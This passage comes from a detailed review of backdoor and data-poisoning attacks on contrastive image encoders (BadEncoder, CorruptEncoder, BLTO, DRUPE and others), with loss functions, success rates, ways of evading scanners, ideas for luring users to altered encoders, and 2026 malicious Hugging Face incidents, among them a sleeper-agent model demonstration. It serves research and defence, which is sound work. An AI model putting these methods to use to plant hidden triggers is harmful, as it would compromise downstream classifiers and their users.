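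Suppose the object is 100 pixels square and fills the left half of a picture 200 pixels wide and 100 tall. A 20-pixel trigger sits in the middle of the right half, and the crops are 50 pixels square. The first crop has a one-third chance of lying inside the object, and the second has a 12% chance of containing the trigger but none of the object. Both happen 4% of the time, or 8% if either crop can be the one showing the object. Over 200 passes through the data, each poisoned picture gives about 16 such pairs. If the picture were 400 pixels wide, the 4% would drop to 0.7%.

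With three reference images and 650 poisoned images (0.5% of ImageNet-100), CorruptEncoder reached a success rate of 96.2% on ImageNet-100, 89.9% on another 100 ImageNet categories, 72.1% on pet breeds and 89% on flowers. PoisonedEncoder's success rates in the same tests ranged from 44.4% to 76.7%. When Zhang and colleagues turned off random cropping, CorruptEncoder's success rate on the other 100 ImageNet categories fell to 2%, but the encoder's accuracy also roughly halved.

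These results are compatible with Saha and colleagues' experiment, in which a square visible in only one view had little effect. In that experiment the dog was visible in both views, so the encoder could match them without using the square. In a composite picture, the view with the trigger may show no part of the object. The trigger is then the only thing in that view that the encoder can rely on, because the background differs from one picture to the next.

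For both attacks, the attacker must know that someone will build a classifier that includes the target class, and that the victim's training uses random crops. He doesn't need to know the architecture, the loss or the pre-training data. Three reference images are far easier to find than half a category, although Zhang and colleagues outlined the objects by hand. In both papers, however, the reference images came from the downstream task's test set. Pictures from the web would probably match the downstream data less well, and the classifier might misclassify some of them.

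### Rehearsing the victim's training

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, returned to a faint trigger spread over the whole picture. They argue that fixed triggers do badly because contrastive training also spreads different images apart, which weakens the link between poisoned pictures and the rest of the target class. Their attack, BLTO, looks for a trigger that survives this, by rehearsing the victim's training on the attacker's own computer:

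$$\max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\, f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_b}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}(x;\theta)$$

The network $g_\psi$ adds the trigger to any image $x$, $x_r$ is a reference image, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are random alterations such as cropping. $D_b$ is a clean dataset plus reference images with the trigger added. The attacker trains a stand-in encoder on $D_b$ for a while, adjusts $g_\psi$ so that the encoder places images with the trigger closer to the target class, and repeats. This problem has the same two levels as PoisonedEncoder's, but the attacker can work on it directly because the encoder and the data are his own.

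In the threat model, the attacker knows nothing about the victim's training method, architecture or data. He needs reference images, a dataset on which to rehearse the attack and the computing power to do so. The downstream task must also include his target class. In the main experiments, the rehearsal used SimSiam and the attacker poisoned 1% of the data, which on ImageNet-100 is about as many images as one category contains.

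BLTO's success rate ranged from 84.6% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.5% to 99.8% on ImageNet-100. The attack worked at least as well against victims who used SimCLR or BYOL as against those who used SimSiam, except for a slightly lower rate with SimCLR on ImageNet-100, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's training method.

A serious objection to these figures is that BLTO's trigger also works on models that nobody has poisoned. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, added the trigger to images and gave them to unpoisoned CIFAR-10 models, which put 80–90% of the images in the target class. Subtracting the success rate on unpoisoned models leaves only 9 to 18 percentage points of BLTO's success rate on CIFAR-10, and 23 to 47 on ImageNet-100.

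If this is right, much of what BLTO learns is a pattern that any encoder would represent as similar to the target class. That is still dangerous, but it is an attack on inputs, and the attacker could skip the poisoning. However, Sun and colleagues report a success rate of about 10% on clean CIFAR-10 encoders. The two papers can't both be right unless their baselines used different triggers.

### Imitating an attacker who controls training

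Someone who runs the training, as in BadEncoder, can simply add a term to the objective that pulls images with the trigger towards the reference images. Chen and colleagues designed Noisy Alignment to produce the same effect with poisoned data alone. The term they want to imitate is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = 1 - \cos\big(f(x_s \oplus p),\, f(x_r)\big)$$

where $x_r$ is a reference image and $x_s \oplus p$ is a shadow image, a picture of something else that the attacker holds, with the trigger $p$ added. Call the two embeddings $v$ (shadow image) and $u$ (reference image, with length 1). Then $v$ splits into a part $\alpha u$ that points in the direction of the reference image and a part $v_\perp$ at right angles to it, and

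$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $v_\perp$ has length 0.8, which gives a similarity of 0.6. Halving $v_\perp$ raises the similarity to 0.83 with no change in $\alpha$. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good attack must also suppress whatever else the picture shows. A picture of a panda still recognisably shows a panda after a trigger is added, and they think earlier data-only attacks failed because those attacks left the panda's features intact.

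The algebra alone doesn't establish this, so support for the method has to come from its results. Cosine similarity depends only on the ratio of the two parts, and when every embedding has length 1, increasing $\alpha$ necessarily shrinks $v_\perp$, so these aren't separate goals.

To imitate the term, the attacker fills one half of a picture with a reference image and the other half with a shadow image that has the trigger at its centre. When one crop falls in each half, the victim's loss pulls the representations of the two images together. This method is similar to the trigger version of PoisonedEncoder, which also pasted a triggered picture of another class beside a reference image. Chen and colleagues derived the best layout and used many more reference images, but did not include PoisonedEncoder in their comparison.

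With 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment's success rate was 84.8% with MoCo v2, 71.4% with BYOL, 97.1% with SimSiam and 64.8% with SimCLR. When the researchers had access to training and paired the images directly, the rate was between 96% and 99% with all four methods. Poisoned data alone came close to this upper limit only with SimSiam.

The attacker again has to assume that the downstream task includes the target class and that training uses random crops. The experiments used as many reference images as poisoned pictures, and on CIFAR-10 the success rate levelled off only at around 1,000 reference images, so the attack loses CorruptEncoder's main advantage of needing few reference images. But the target class doesn't have to be in the pre-training data. With reference images from ImageNet categories absent from pre-training, the success rate was 77.1% with MoCo v2 and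 84.3% with SimSiam.

Half-and-half pictures are also conspicuous. Dai and colleagues compared poisoned ImageNet-100 pictures with their originals on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Noisy Alignment's pictures scored 0.22, compared with 0.99 for SSL-Backdoor and CTRL. However, Liu and colleagues found that side-by-side pictures occur naturally on the web, so a filter that removed them all would also remove unpoisoned ones.

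### Six attacks in one test

Each of these papers compared its own attack with rival attacks that its authors had set up. Dai and colleagues had no new attack to promote and wanted to know which existing ones a dataset owner could reuse as a watermark, to show later that somebody had trained on the data. They tested six attacks by poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the target class, and training encoders with SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. They then ran four of the attacks on ImageNet-100.

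| Attack | Success rate on CIFAR-10 | Success rate on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 13% (MoCo v2) to 39% (BYOL) | near chance |
| CTRL | 10% (MoCo v2) to 97.9% (SimCLR) | near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | about 10%, which is chance | not tested |
| CorruptEncoder | about 10%, which is chance | not tested |
| BLTO | 90.8% (SimCLR) to 92.8% (BYOL) | about 10 points lower, unstable |
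| Noisy Alignment | above 88%, and nearly 100% with SimCLR and BYOL | 85% (MoCo v2) to nearly 100% |

Only BLTO and Noisy Alignment remained effective on ImageNet-100. The evidence is stronger for Noisy Alignment, because Dai and colleagues compared BLTO's results with chance rather than with those of a clean encoder shown BLTO's trigger. Chen and colleagues' objection therefore applies to these figures too.

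SSL-Backdoor's failure on ImageNet-100 may be weak evidence against the attack. Dai and colleagues attribute the failure to their fixed patch size. The patch covered a substantial part of a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image but only a tiny part of a 224×224 ImageNet-100 image.

They explain the failure of PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder differently. In their view, both attacks assume that the target class is absent from the pre-training data, so that nothing interferes when the encoder learns to associate the trigger with that class. CIFAR-10 contains thousands of clean images of trucks, which would prevent a stable association.

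Most of the evidence is against this explanation. Neither original threat model includes such an assumption, and the attacker in PoisonedEncoder doesn't know what the pre-training data contains. PoisonedEncoder reached 96.54% with "airplane" as the target and an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, which has as many airplanes as trucks. CorruptEncoder reached 96.2% with ImageNet-100 as both the pre-training data and the downstream task, so the target class was again present in the pre-training data.

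Noisy Alignment's success is even harder to reconcile with the explanation. This attack also relies on crops from composite pictures, yet it worked in the same test with the same clean trucks. Dai and colleagues could have checked their explanation by removing the trucks from CIFAR-10 and repeating the test, but they dropped the two attacks from their later experiments.

Other causes seem more likely. Dai and colleagues describe only the version of PoisonedEncoder that targets chosen pictures and has no trigger. If they ran that version, we would expect a success rate at chance on images with a trigger.

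The length of training may affect CorruptEncoder's success rate. Chen and colleagues found that on ImageNet-100 the rate reached 60–80% within the first 50 to 100 passes through the data with MoCo v2 and BYOL, and then often declined. Zhang and colleagues trained for 200 passes with MoCo v2, whereas Dai and colleagues trained for 600. Chen and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training, which spread embeddings apart, weaken the association between trigger and object. This conjecture fits the reason Sun and colleagues gave for designing BLTO.

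The common test also doesn't match the purpose of the two attacks. Both papers define success by how a downstream classifier behaves on a task the attacker chose, while Dai and colleagues judged the encoder itself, using a class from its pre-training data. Their test is outside the stated threat models, but not far outside, because recognising trucks is an ordinary downstream task and an attacker with pictures of trucks ought to be able to attack it.

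So the success rates that the original papers reported may still hold in their own settings, but the test suggests that an attacker couldn't count on them, because he doesn't control how long the victim trains or which method the victim uses.

Comparing the papers' results on ImageNet-100 gives the same impression. For each paper, the table shows the range of results across the training methods it used. CorruptEncoder used only MoCo v2 for these figures, and the Noisy Alignment paper tested an improved version of CorruptEncoder.

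| Attack | CorruptEncoder paper | BLTO paper | Noisy Alignment paper | Common test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 5.5% | 6–14% | 34–70% | near chance |
| CTRL | 28.8% | 36–47% | 0–5% | near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | 76.7% | – | – | – |
| CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | – | 20–55% | – |
| BLTO | – | 96–99.8% | 32–78% | about 80% |
| Noisy Alignment | – | – | 65–97% | 85–100% |

SSL-Backdoor's success rate is 5.5% in one paper and as high as 70% in another, and CTRL's ranges from almost 50% to almost zero. The papers differ in target class, length of training and poisoning rate, so these figures may all be correct. But in almost every comparison, the attack that a paper introduces scores highest. The one exception is in the Noisy Alignment paper, where BLTO has the highest raw score with BYOL. Noisy Alignment is the only newer attack to have stayed above 60% on ImageNet-100 both in its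 own paper and in someone else's tests, without an unresolved dispute about the baseline.

### Captions as labels

The attacks above find substitutes for a label that the attacker can't write. In image-text training, he may be able to write a caption, which is very like a label. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, put a small checkerboard patch on all kinds of pictures and gave each one a caption that mentions the target class, such as a sentence containing the word "basketball". Image-text training pulls the embedding of each picture towards that of its caption. It also pulls real pictures of basketball towards similar captions, so the embeddings of patched pictures end up near theirs, even though the patch never appeared in a picture of basketball. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a survey, treats this work as the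 foundation for many later attacks, including BLTO.

A caption is slightly less useful to an attacker than a label. In supervised training, the label is fixed, so the model has to adapt to it. In image-text training, the model can also reduce its loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's, which leaves the image encoder clean. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, since the model can more easily change how it embeds one patch than how it embeds hundreds of sentences.

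Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 of the 3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a dataset of captioned web pictures, and got a success rate of about 50% against zero-shot classifiers. Pairs of pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. The attacker had no access to anything downstream. Zero-shot classifiers were sometimes vulnerable when a linear probe on the same encoder wasn't, and Carlini and Terzis didn't explain why. One possible reason is that a zero-shot classifier compares pictures directly with sentences like those the attacker used, while a linear probe draws its boundaries from real photographs.

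These 300 images amount to a poisoning rate of 0.01%. Noisy Alignment, without captions, needed a similar number, about 260, to pass 50% on ImageNet-100. Its poisoning rate was twenty times higher, at 0.2%, because ImageNet-100 is a much smaller dataset. Nobody has tested whether 260 composite images would be enough among 3 million.

Better evidence that captions help comes from tests on the same kind of model. Chen and colleagues took the poisoned pictures from several image-only attacks and added them to CLIP's training data. SSL-Backdoor's simple square then reached 99.9%, which is more than it achieved with any image-only method in the same paper. In another test, they wrote captions naming the target class for 250 pictures with the trigger, out of 50,000, and the success rate was 100%. (They give this as 0.05% of the data, but it is 0.5%.)

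A caption works as a label only if the model has learned what its words refer to. Zhang and colleagues repeated Carlini and Terzis's attack on half a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, poisoning 0.1% of them. It succeeded 94% of the time for "street sign" and 96% for "ski mask". For "Rottweiler" and "Komondor" the rate was 0%, and for "lorikeet" 0.1%, because the dataset had few captioned pictures of these animals. The attack had moved the patch close to the word "Rottweiler" in the model's embedding space, but the model hadn't learned to place that word near pictures of Rottweilers.

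Zhang and colleagues then used half of the poisoned pairs to teach the model the word, by combining the caption with a cut-out of the real animal. This raised success rates to 57% for Rottweilers, 60.9% for Komondors and 89% for lorikeets.

The best target therefore depends on the kind of training. When a model trains only on unlabelled images, a rare subject suits an attacker who has to supply a large share of the category's images. When it trains with captions, a common subject is easier, because the model learns the word from other people's pictures. A common subject also suits an attacker who buys expired domains and can't rewrite the captions, since more of the links for sale will already have captions that mention it.

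## Altering an encoder before it is released

An attacker who only supplies data has to hope that the victim's training will form the association he wants. A release-stage attacker changes a finished encoder's weights until the trigger works and can test the result before uploading it, but he has to get people to use his version.

Jia and colleagues attack the encoder before release because an attacker may be unable to tamper with a classifier's downstream training. A downstream builder may collect and label pictures where no outsider can reach them, and a zero-shot classifier has no downstream training at all. Both kinds of builder still take the encoder from somebody else, and many take the same one. Tao, Wang and colleagues, in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (2024), add that few users have the resources for full fine-tuning, which roughly halved the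 success rate of their own attack.

One altered encoder can support several attacks at once. Jia and colleagues planted three triggers in a single encoder, each for a different downstream task, and got attack success rates of 93.35% on traffic signs and 100% on the other two tasks. But the attacker has to choose the tasks and target classes in advance, a requirement that a later attack, TransTroj, is designed to remove. Jia and colleagues don't report what a trigger does in a task the attacker never planned for. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a trigger meant for "automobile" caused most traffic signs to be classified as one speed limit, so a trigger may well cause errors in unplanned tasks too, though not ones the attacker chose.

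### The dishonest provider and the republisher

BadEncoder's threat model covers two attackers. One is a provider who trains an encoder, plants a backdoor in it and shares it. He has the pre-training data, and users take his encoder because they trust him. The other is a third party who downloads a clean encoder, adds a backdoor and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. He doesn't have to pay for pre-training, but he has no reputation and may never have seen the original data.

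Both attackers need a clean encoder, some unlabelled images, and one or more reference images of the target class, which they can find on the web. Neither sees the downstream data or alters downstream training.

The republisher's lack of pre-training data matters little. Jia and colleagues altered an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 using three sets of 10,000 shadow images. With images from the pre-training data, the attack succeeded 99.55% of the time on STL-10, 98.19% on traffic signs and 98.30% on house numbers. With photographs of food, the rates on the same datasets were 98.15%, 93.27% and 84.80%. The main difference between the two attackers is therefore whether users trust them. Jia and colleagues note that their attack only affects people who take an encoder from an untrustworthy source.

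That condition may be easier to meet than it sounds, because an intruder can tamper with an honest provider's files. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a demonstration in which Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor in a language model by changing fewer than ten of its neurons. Microsoft pointed out that an intruder could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. An intruder could reach an image encoder in the same ways and take advantage of the provider's reputation. BadEncoder's results with food photographs suggest that the intruder wouldn't need the training data.

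### What BadEncoder optimises

Call the clean encoder $f$ and the altered copy $f'$. Let $D_s$ be the shadow data, $R$ the set of reference images, and $x \oplus e$ the image $x$ with the trigger added. For one task and one target class, the attacker adjusts the weights of $f'$ to minimise

$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative importance of the terms, and

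$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D_s|\,|R|}\sum_{x \in D_s}\sum_{r \in R} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Minimising $L_0$ makes the encoder give any picture with the trigger an embedding close to that of the reference image, so a downstream classifier should classify both the same way. Minimising $L_2$ keeps the embeddings of ordinary pictures close to what they were, so classifiers built on the altered encoder remain accurate and nobody has a reason to suspect the encoder.

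$L_1$ holds the reference image in place, which $L_0$ alone does not do. $L_0$ only measures how close the triggered pictures are to the reference image, say a truck. The attacker wants training to move the triggered pictures to the truck, but training could equally move the truck to the triggered pictures, where a classifier might no longer recognise it. Carlini and Terzis had the same problem with captions.

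As an invented example, suppose triggered pictures start with an average similarity of 0.2 to the reference image and the three terms count equally. Before any change, $f'$ and $f$ are identical, so $L_1$ and $L_2$ are both −1 and the total is −2.2. If training moves the triggered pictures to a similarity of 0.95 with the reference image and only slightly disturbs everything else, the total might be −0.95 − 0.99 − 0.98 = −2.92. If training instead moves the reference image until its similarity with its old embedding is only 0.3, the total is −0.95 − 0.3 − 0.98 = −2.23, barely better than the starting total. Without $L_1$, both solutions would score −1.93.

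Jia and colleagues removed each loss term in turn, using an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, with STL-10 as the downstream task and "truck" as the target class. A classifier built on the clean encoder was 76.14% accurate.

| Term removed | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| $L_0$ | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| $L_1$ | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| $L_2$ | 50.08% | 9.09% |

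Without $L_0$, nothing connects the trigger with trucks, and the success rate is about the same as chance. The result without $L_2$ is more surprising, since that term is meant to protect accuracy rather than make the attack work. Jia and colleagues explain that the damaged classifier no longer classified the reference image as a truck. The triggered images may still have clustered around it as planned.

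### Results against the baseline

In the main experiments, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering about a tenth of a small image or a twentieth of a large one, and the attacker had one reference image for each target class. Jia and colleagues altered two encoders they had trained themselves and two public ones: one that Google had trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, and OpenAI's CLIP image encoder. They had no access to CLIP's training data and used CIFAR-10 images as shadow data instead. Each cell gives the baseline success rate, followed by the rate with the backdoor.

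| Encoder | Traffic signs | House numbers | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 2.79% → 98.64% | 37.53% → 99.14% | 10.38% → 99.73% |
| Trained on STL-10 | 1.67% → 95.04% | 46.11% → 97.64% | 12.30% → 98.51% |
| Google's | 5.47% → 98.93% | 32.28% → 99.93% | 10.24% → 99.99% |
| CLIP, with a trained classifier | 5.37% → 99.33% | 20.79% → 99.99% | 10.00% → 99.81% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 1.96% → 99.82% | 53.55% → 100% | 10.08% → 99.96% |

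On house numbers, the clean model with the CIFAR-10 encoder classified 62.47% of the triggered pictures as something other than "one". The backdoor changed the prediction to "one" for at least 98.6% of these pictures, a lower bound that assumes all of the attack's failures were among them. For the STL-10 encoder, the corresponding figure is at least 95.6%.

However, I would discount two of the zero-shot results. CLIP's clean zero-shot classifier recognised only 11.73% of house numbers, little better than guessing among ten digits, and it already classified more than half of the triggered pictures as "zero", the target class in that test. On traffic signs it was right 29.83% of the time. Neither classifier is accurate enough to deploy. The evidence that altering an encoder before release threatens useful zero-shot classifiers therefore comes from the test on everyday objects, where accuracy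 was 94.60% before the attack and 92.80% after it.

Accuracy on clean pictures mostly stayed within a percentage point of the original encoder's. On pictures of house numbers, however, the two encoders the researchers had trained themselves became more accurate after the attack, by about 10 points for the CIFAR-10 encoder. Someone republishing such an encoder could truthfully advertise it as an improvement. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to produce better features for a noisy dataset.

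The Latent Backdoor Attack, an older method for transfer learning, plants the backdoor in a classifier that other people then adapt to their own tasks. Jia and colleagues gave it labelled images from half of the non-target images in the downstream test set, which is much more than BadEncoder's attacker has. Its attack success rate was still only 12.63% on traffic signs, 24.16% on house numbers and 12.77% on STL-10, while BadEncoder's exceeded 98% in the same comparison. Changing the encoder directly seems to matter more than having downstream labels.

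Unlike most of the data-only attacks, BadEncoder has also worked for other researchers. Tao and colleagues ran it on nine combinations of encoder and task and got an average success rate of 99.01%. But they used Jia and colleagues' reference images, so their results don't show how well the attack would work with new ones.

### Three photographs of trucks

That limitation matters because the results above depend on the finished classifier correctly recognising the reference image, which the attacker can't check. Jia and colleagues assume in their main experiments that it does, then use three photographs of trucks from the web to test what happens when it doesn't.

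| Reference image | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Truck 0 (used in the main experiments) | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Truck 1 | 76.10% | 11.64% |
| Truck 2 | 75.63% | 0.23% |
| All three | 75.33% | 99.24% |

The classifiers recognised the first truck image but not the other two. In PoisonedEncoder, an embedding close to that of a misclassified dog image also didn't help the attacker.

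The 0.23% is so low that the trigger must have had some effect. About a tenth of the test pictures show trucks, and a classifier that ignored the trigger would have labeled most of them correctly, so the trigger must have moved even real trucks out of the truck class. The backdoor probably gathered the triggered pictures around Truck 2 as intended, but the classifier misclassified Truck 2. The attack would still be effective sabotage, and would fail only if the attacker specifically wanted the answer "truck".

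The obvious remedy is to use several reference images, and Jia and colleagues conclude that only one of them needs to be classified correctly. If so, the attacker needs only a few more images. Suppose that each web photograph independently has a one-in-three chance of being classified correctly, the rate in this small sample. Three photographs would then all fail about 30% of the time, and ten less than 2% of the time. However, the conclusion comes from one set of three trucks. With one good image and nine bad ones, $L_0$ would pull the triggered pictures mostly towards the bad ones, and nobody has tested whether the attack would still work.

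Tao and colleagues found that their attack, DRUPE, worked well with randomly chosen reference images. DRUPE pulls each triggered picture only towards the nearest reference image. Across five random sets of three reference images, the average success rate was 96.31%, with little variation. The rate fell to 68.23% when they deliberately picked three images with unusual embeddings for their class. But to know which images were unusual, they must have had many examples of the class, and a random picture from such a collection may be easier for the classifier than one from the web.

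An attacker can also test his reference images in advance by building his own classifier from public pictures. How well this would work depends on how closely his classifier resembles the victim's, which Jia and colleagues didn't study.

Zero-shot classifiers remove most of this guesswork. When Tao and colleagues attacked CLIP, they pulled the embeddings of triggered pictures towards the embedding of the sentence "A photo of a truck" instead of towards that of a photograph. The victim's classifier will use that sentence or a similar one, so the attacker needs no reference image, only the name of the class and a reasonable guess at the wording.

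### Making the backdoor harder to notice

BadEncoder leaves two conspicuous signs. The white square is visible in the picture, and the encoder gives all triggered pictures almost the same embedding. In one altered encoder, Tao and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.99 between the embeddings of triggered pictures and 0.27 between those of ordinary pictures.

DRUPE uses BadEncoder's threat model, but the attacker also tries to make the embeddings of triggered pictures resemble those of ordinary pictures. The table gives averages over the nine encoder-task combinations that Tao and colleagues tested.

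| | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.01% | 97.65% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 81.31% | 80.52% |
| Similarity between triggered pictures | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Similarity between ordinary pictures | 0.33 | 0.31 |

An attacker who uses DRUPE loses little attack success here, and in one test an encoder scanner that identified all ten BadEncoder encoders missed all ten of DRUPE's. The loss was larger on CLIP, where DRUPE's zero-shot success rate on everyday objects was 91.37%, against 99.53% for BadEncoder. It was larger still on a vision transformer (the type of network that DINOv3 uses) trained with Mugs, a newer method, where DRUPE succeeded 84.00% of the time. The reviewers who accepted the DRUPE paper complained that its main experiments used dated methods and architectures, and a single result with Mugs doesn't establish how well the attack would work on current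 encoders.

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for a less visible trigger than BadEncoder's square. They first tried faint triggers from research on supervised learning, otherwise following BadEncoder. WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, had an average success rate of 10.93% over six combinations of encoder and task, and two photo filters reached 25.90% and 21.46%.

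They blame contrastive learning, because an encoder trained this way has learned to ignore anything that resembles the alterations used to make its views. In their formal version, $S$ is the set of alterations used in pre-training, and a perfectly trained encoder satisfies

$$f(A_1(x)) = f(A_2(x)) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } A_1, A_2 \in S$$

If the trigger $T$ belongs to $S$, then $f(T(x))$ equals $f(A(x))$ for every other alteration $A$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can plant a backdoor with such a trigger.

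This goes too far, because the equation describes the clean encoder. A release-stage attacker changes the weights, and the altered encoder need not satisfy the same equation. The argument does explain why the attack is difficult. A trigger that resembles ordinary changes in colour is hard to separate from clean pictures with unusual colours, which the attacker wants the encoder to still treat normally. The low success rates of existing faint triggers are better evidence of this difficulty than the theorem is.

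Their own attack, INACTIVE, uses a neural network to design a trigger that differs from the usual alterations but is still hard for people to see. It averaged 99.09% over the same six combinations, compared with 96.89% for DRUPE. It also averaged 98.66% on Google's ImageNet encoder and reached 99.95% on house numbers with CLIP and a trained classifier. Its triggered CIFAR-10 pictures scored 0.96 in structural similarity to the originals, compared with 0.84 for pictures with the white square.

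INACTIVE's attacker needs to know more than BadEncoder's, although Zhang and colleagues say they adopt the same threat model. The attacker must know how the provider trained the encoder, including which data augmentations the provider used. A dishonest provider already knows this, and someone who republishes another provider's encoder can often find it in the documentation.

Hiding the trigger also matters less here than in a data-only attack, where the poisoned pictures have to pass any checks the dataset's curator makes. A release-stage attacker publishes only weights, so only people who look at the classifier's inputs when he uses the trigger might see it. A hidden trigger still helps if, for example, a human moderator reviews uploads. But the attacker must be able to edit the image file to add a hidden trigger, whereas he could in principle print a visible one, such as a white square,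 and stick it on a real object.

Both papers correctly present the attacker who alters an encoder before release as more capable, but their claim that this attack requires weaker assumptions is doubtful. Tao and colleagues say that SSL-Backdoor and CTRL make a much stronger assumption than theirs, because the downstream dataset has to be the same as the pre-training dataset. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to CTRL and BLTO. Yue and colleagues' results on STL-10 showed that the two datasets need not be identical, although the target class must appear in both. More importantly, the attackers in Tao's and Zhang's papers must rewrite the encoder's weights and then get people to use it. Whether that is a weaker assumption than posting poisoned pictures depends on how hard it is to get people to use an altered encoder.

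### Malicious repositories and altered weights

Several incidents in 2026 show that people download models from impostors. In May, a repository on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. It topped the site's trending list and had about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of these downloads were probably fake. HiddenLayer, the security firm that discovered the repository, said the numbers "were almost certainly artificially inflated" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*).

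*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in the autumn the security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of the language model Qwen2. The most popular had 28,412 downloads, and Hugging Face's automated checks didn't flag it. Hugging Face and another platform deleted the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security warned that the number of downloads isn't the number of infected machines, though the attacker did earn about $5,000 in cryptocurrency.

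Both cases used malicious programs rather than a backdoor of the kind that BadEncoder plants. A model repository can contain programs as well as weights, and Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, describe running untrusted code while a model loads as a critical security concern. The fake Privacy Filter came with a script that installed password-stealing software. The most popular fake Qwen2 contained no model, only a program that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. In late November, attackers set up at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty, as part of a campaign to lure people looking for game cheats, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*.

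One November discovery comes closer, because the model's answers were part of the attack. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that a researcher examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the case the researcher studied most closely, the attackers had added a Windows virus to the end of a working language model's file. They left the weights unchanged but altered the template that formats conversations, so that each answer began with a command that would start the virus if the user ran it.

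These incidents show that criminals use this route, but not that anyone has used it to send altered weights. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus either. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of the security firm Exabeam, told ITPro in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence", although he thought the research warranted preparation.

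The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that altered weights are rare. The researcher who found the five repositories has released a tool that looks for hidden programs and suspicious instructions. Such a tool can't find a backdoor that consists only of small changes to the weights of a model that otherwise works normally.

A better reason to expect criminals to prefer malware is that it makes money as soon as somebody runs it. Someone who republishes an altered encoder has to wait until a user builds a classifier on it, hope that the classifier includes the target class, and then find a way to show it a picture with the trigger. The encoder also has to work well enough for people to keep using it, so the attacker can't just upload a repository without a model. This makes the attack more plausible for someone targeting a particular system than for someone who wants quick money from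 strangers.

Distributing an altered encoder also suits a patient attacker, because deleting the malicious repository stops new downloads but doesn't affect the classifiers that people have already built. A user whose passwords are stolen will look for the cause, but an altered encoder keeps working, so its users have no similar reason to investigate.

An attacker who republishes an encoder still has to give people a reason to choose his copy when the original is free. The other six repositories that HiddenLayer linked to the fake Privacy Filter suggest how he could do this. Most were named as converted, distilled or uncensored versions of well-known models, which people have a reason to get from someone other than the original developer. An attacker could similarly offer an encoder "adapted for traffic signs", and the people who chose it would be likely to build a classifier with a class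 for stop signs.

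## Binding triggers to embeddings without knowing the downstream task

An attacker who republishes an encoder "adapted for traffic signs" has a fair idea of what people will build with it, but one who publishes a general-purpose encoder does not. Users of a general-purpose encoder may sort waste, recognise pet breeds or grade X-rays, and many won't have chosen their labels when the attacker uploads the weights.

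The attacker controls where inputs land in the embedding space. A downstream classifier divides this space into regions and gives each region a label. If the altered encoder sends every input with the trigger to the same point, that point lies in one region, so the classifier gives all those inputs the same label, whatever else they contain.

In this embedding-level threat model, the attacker can change the encoder's weights, as in BadEncoder, but he has no downstream data and claims not to know the task. He picks a point in embedding space and makes the encoder map triggered inputs to it. If he picks the point arbitrarily, he doesn't have to guess the task, but he can't control which label the downstream classifier gives those inputs. If he places it near the embeddings of images from a class he wants, he has to guess that the task includes that class.

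### Preset vectors

NeuBA, which Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, picks the points arbitrarily. The attacker chooses several triggers, assigns each trigger $e$ a vector $v_e$, and pre-trains the encoder with the loss

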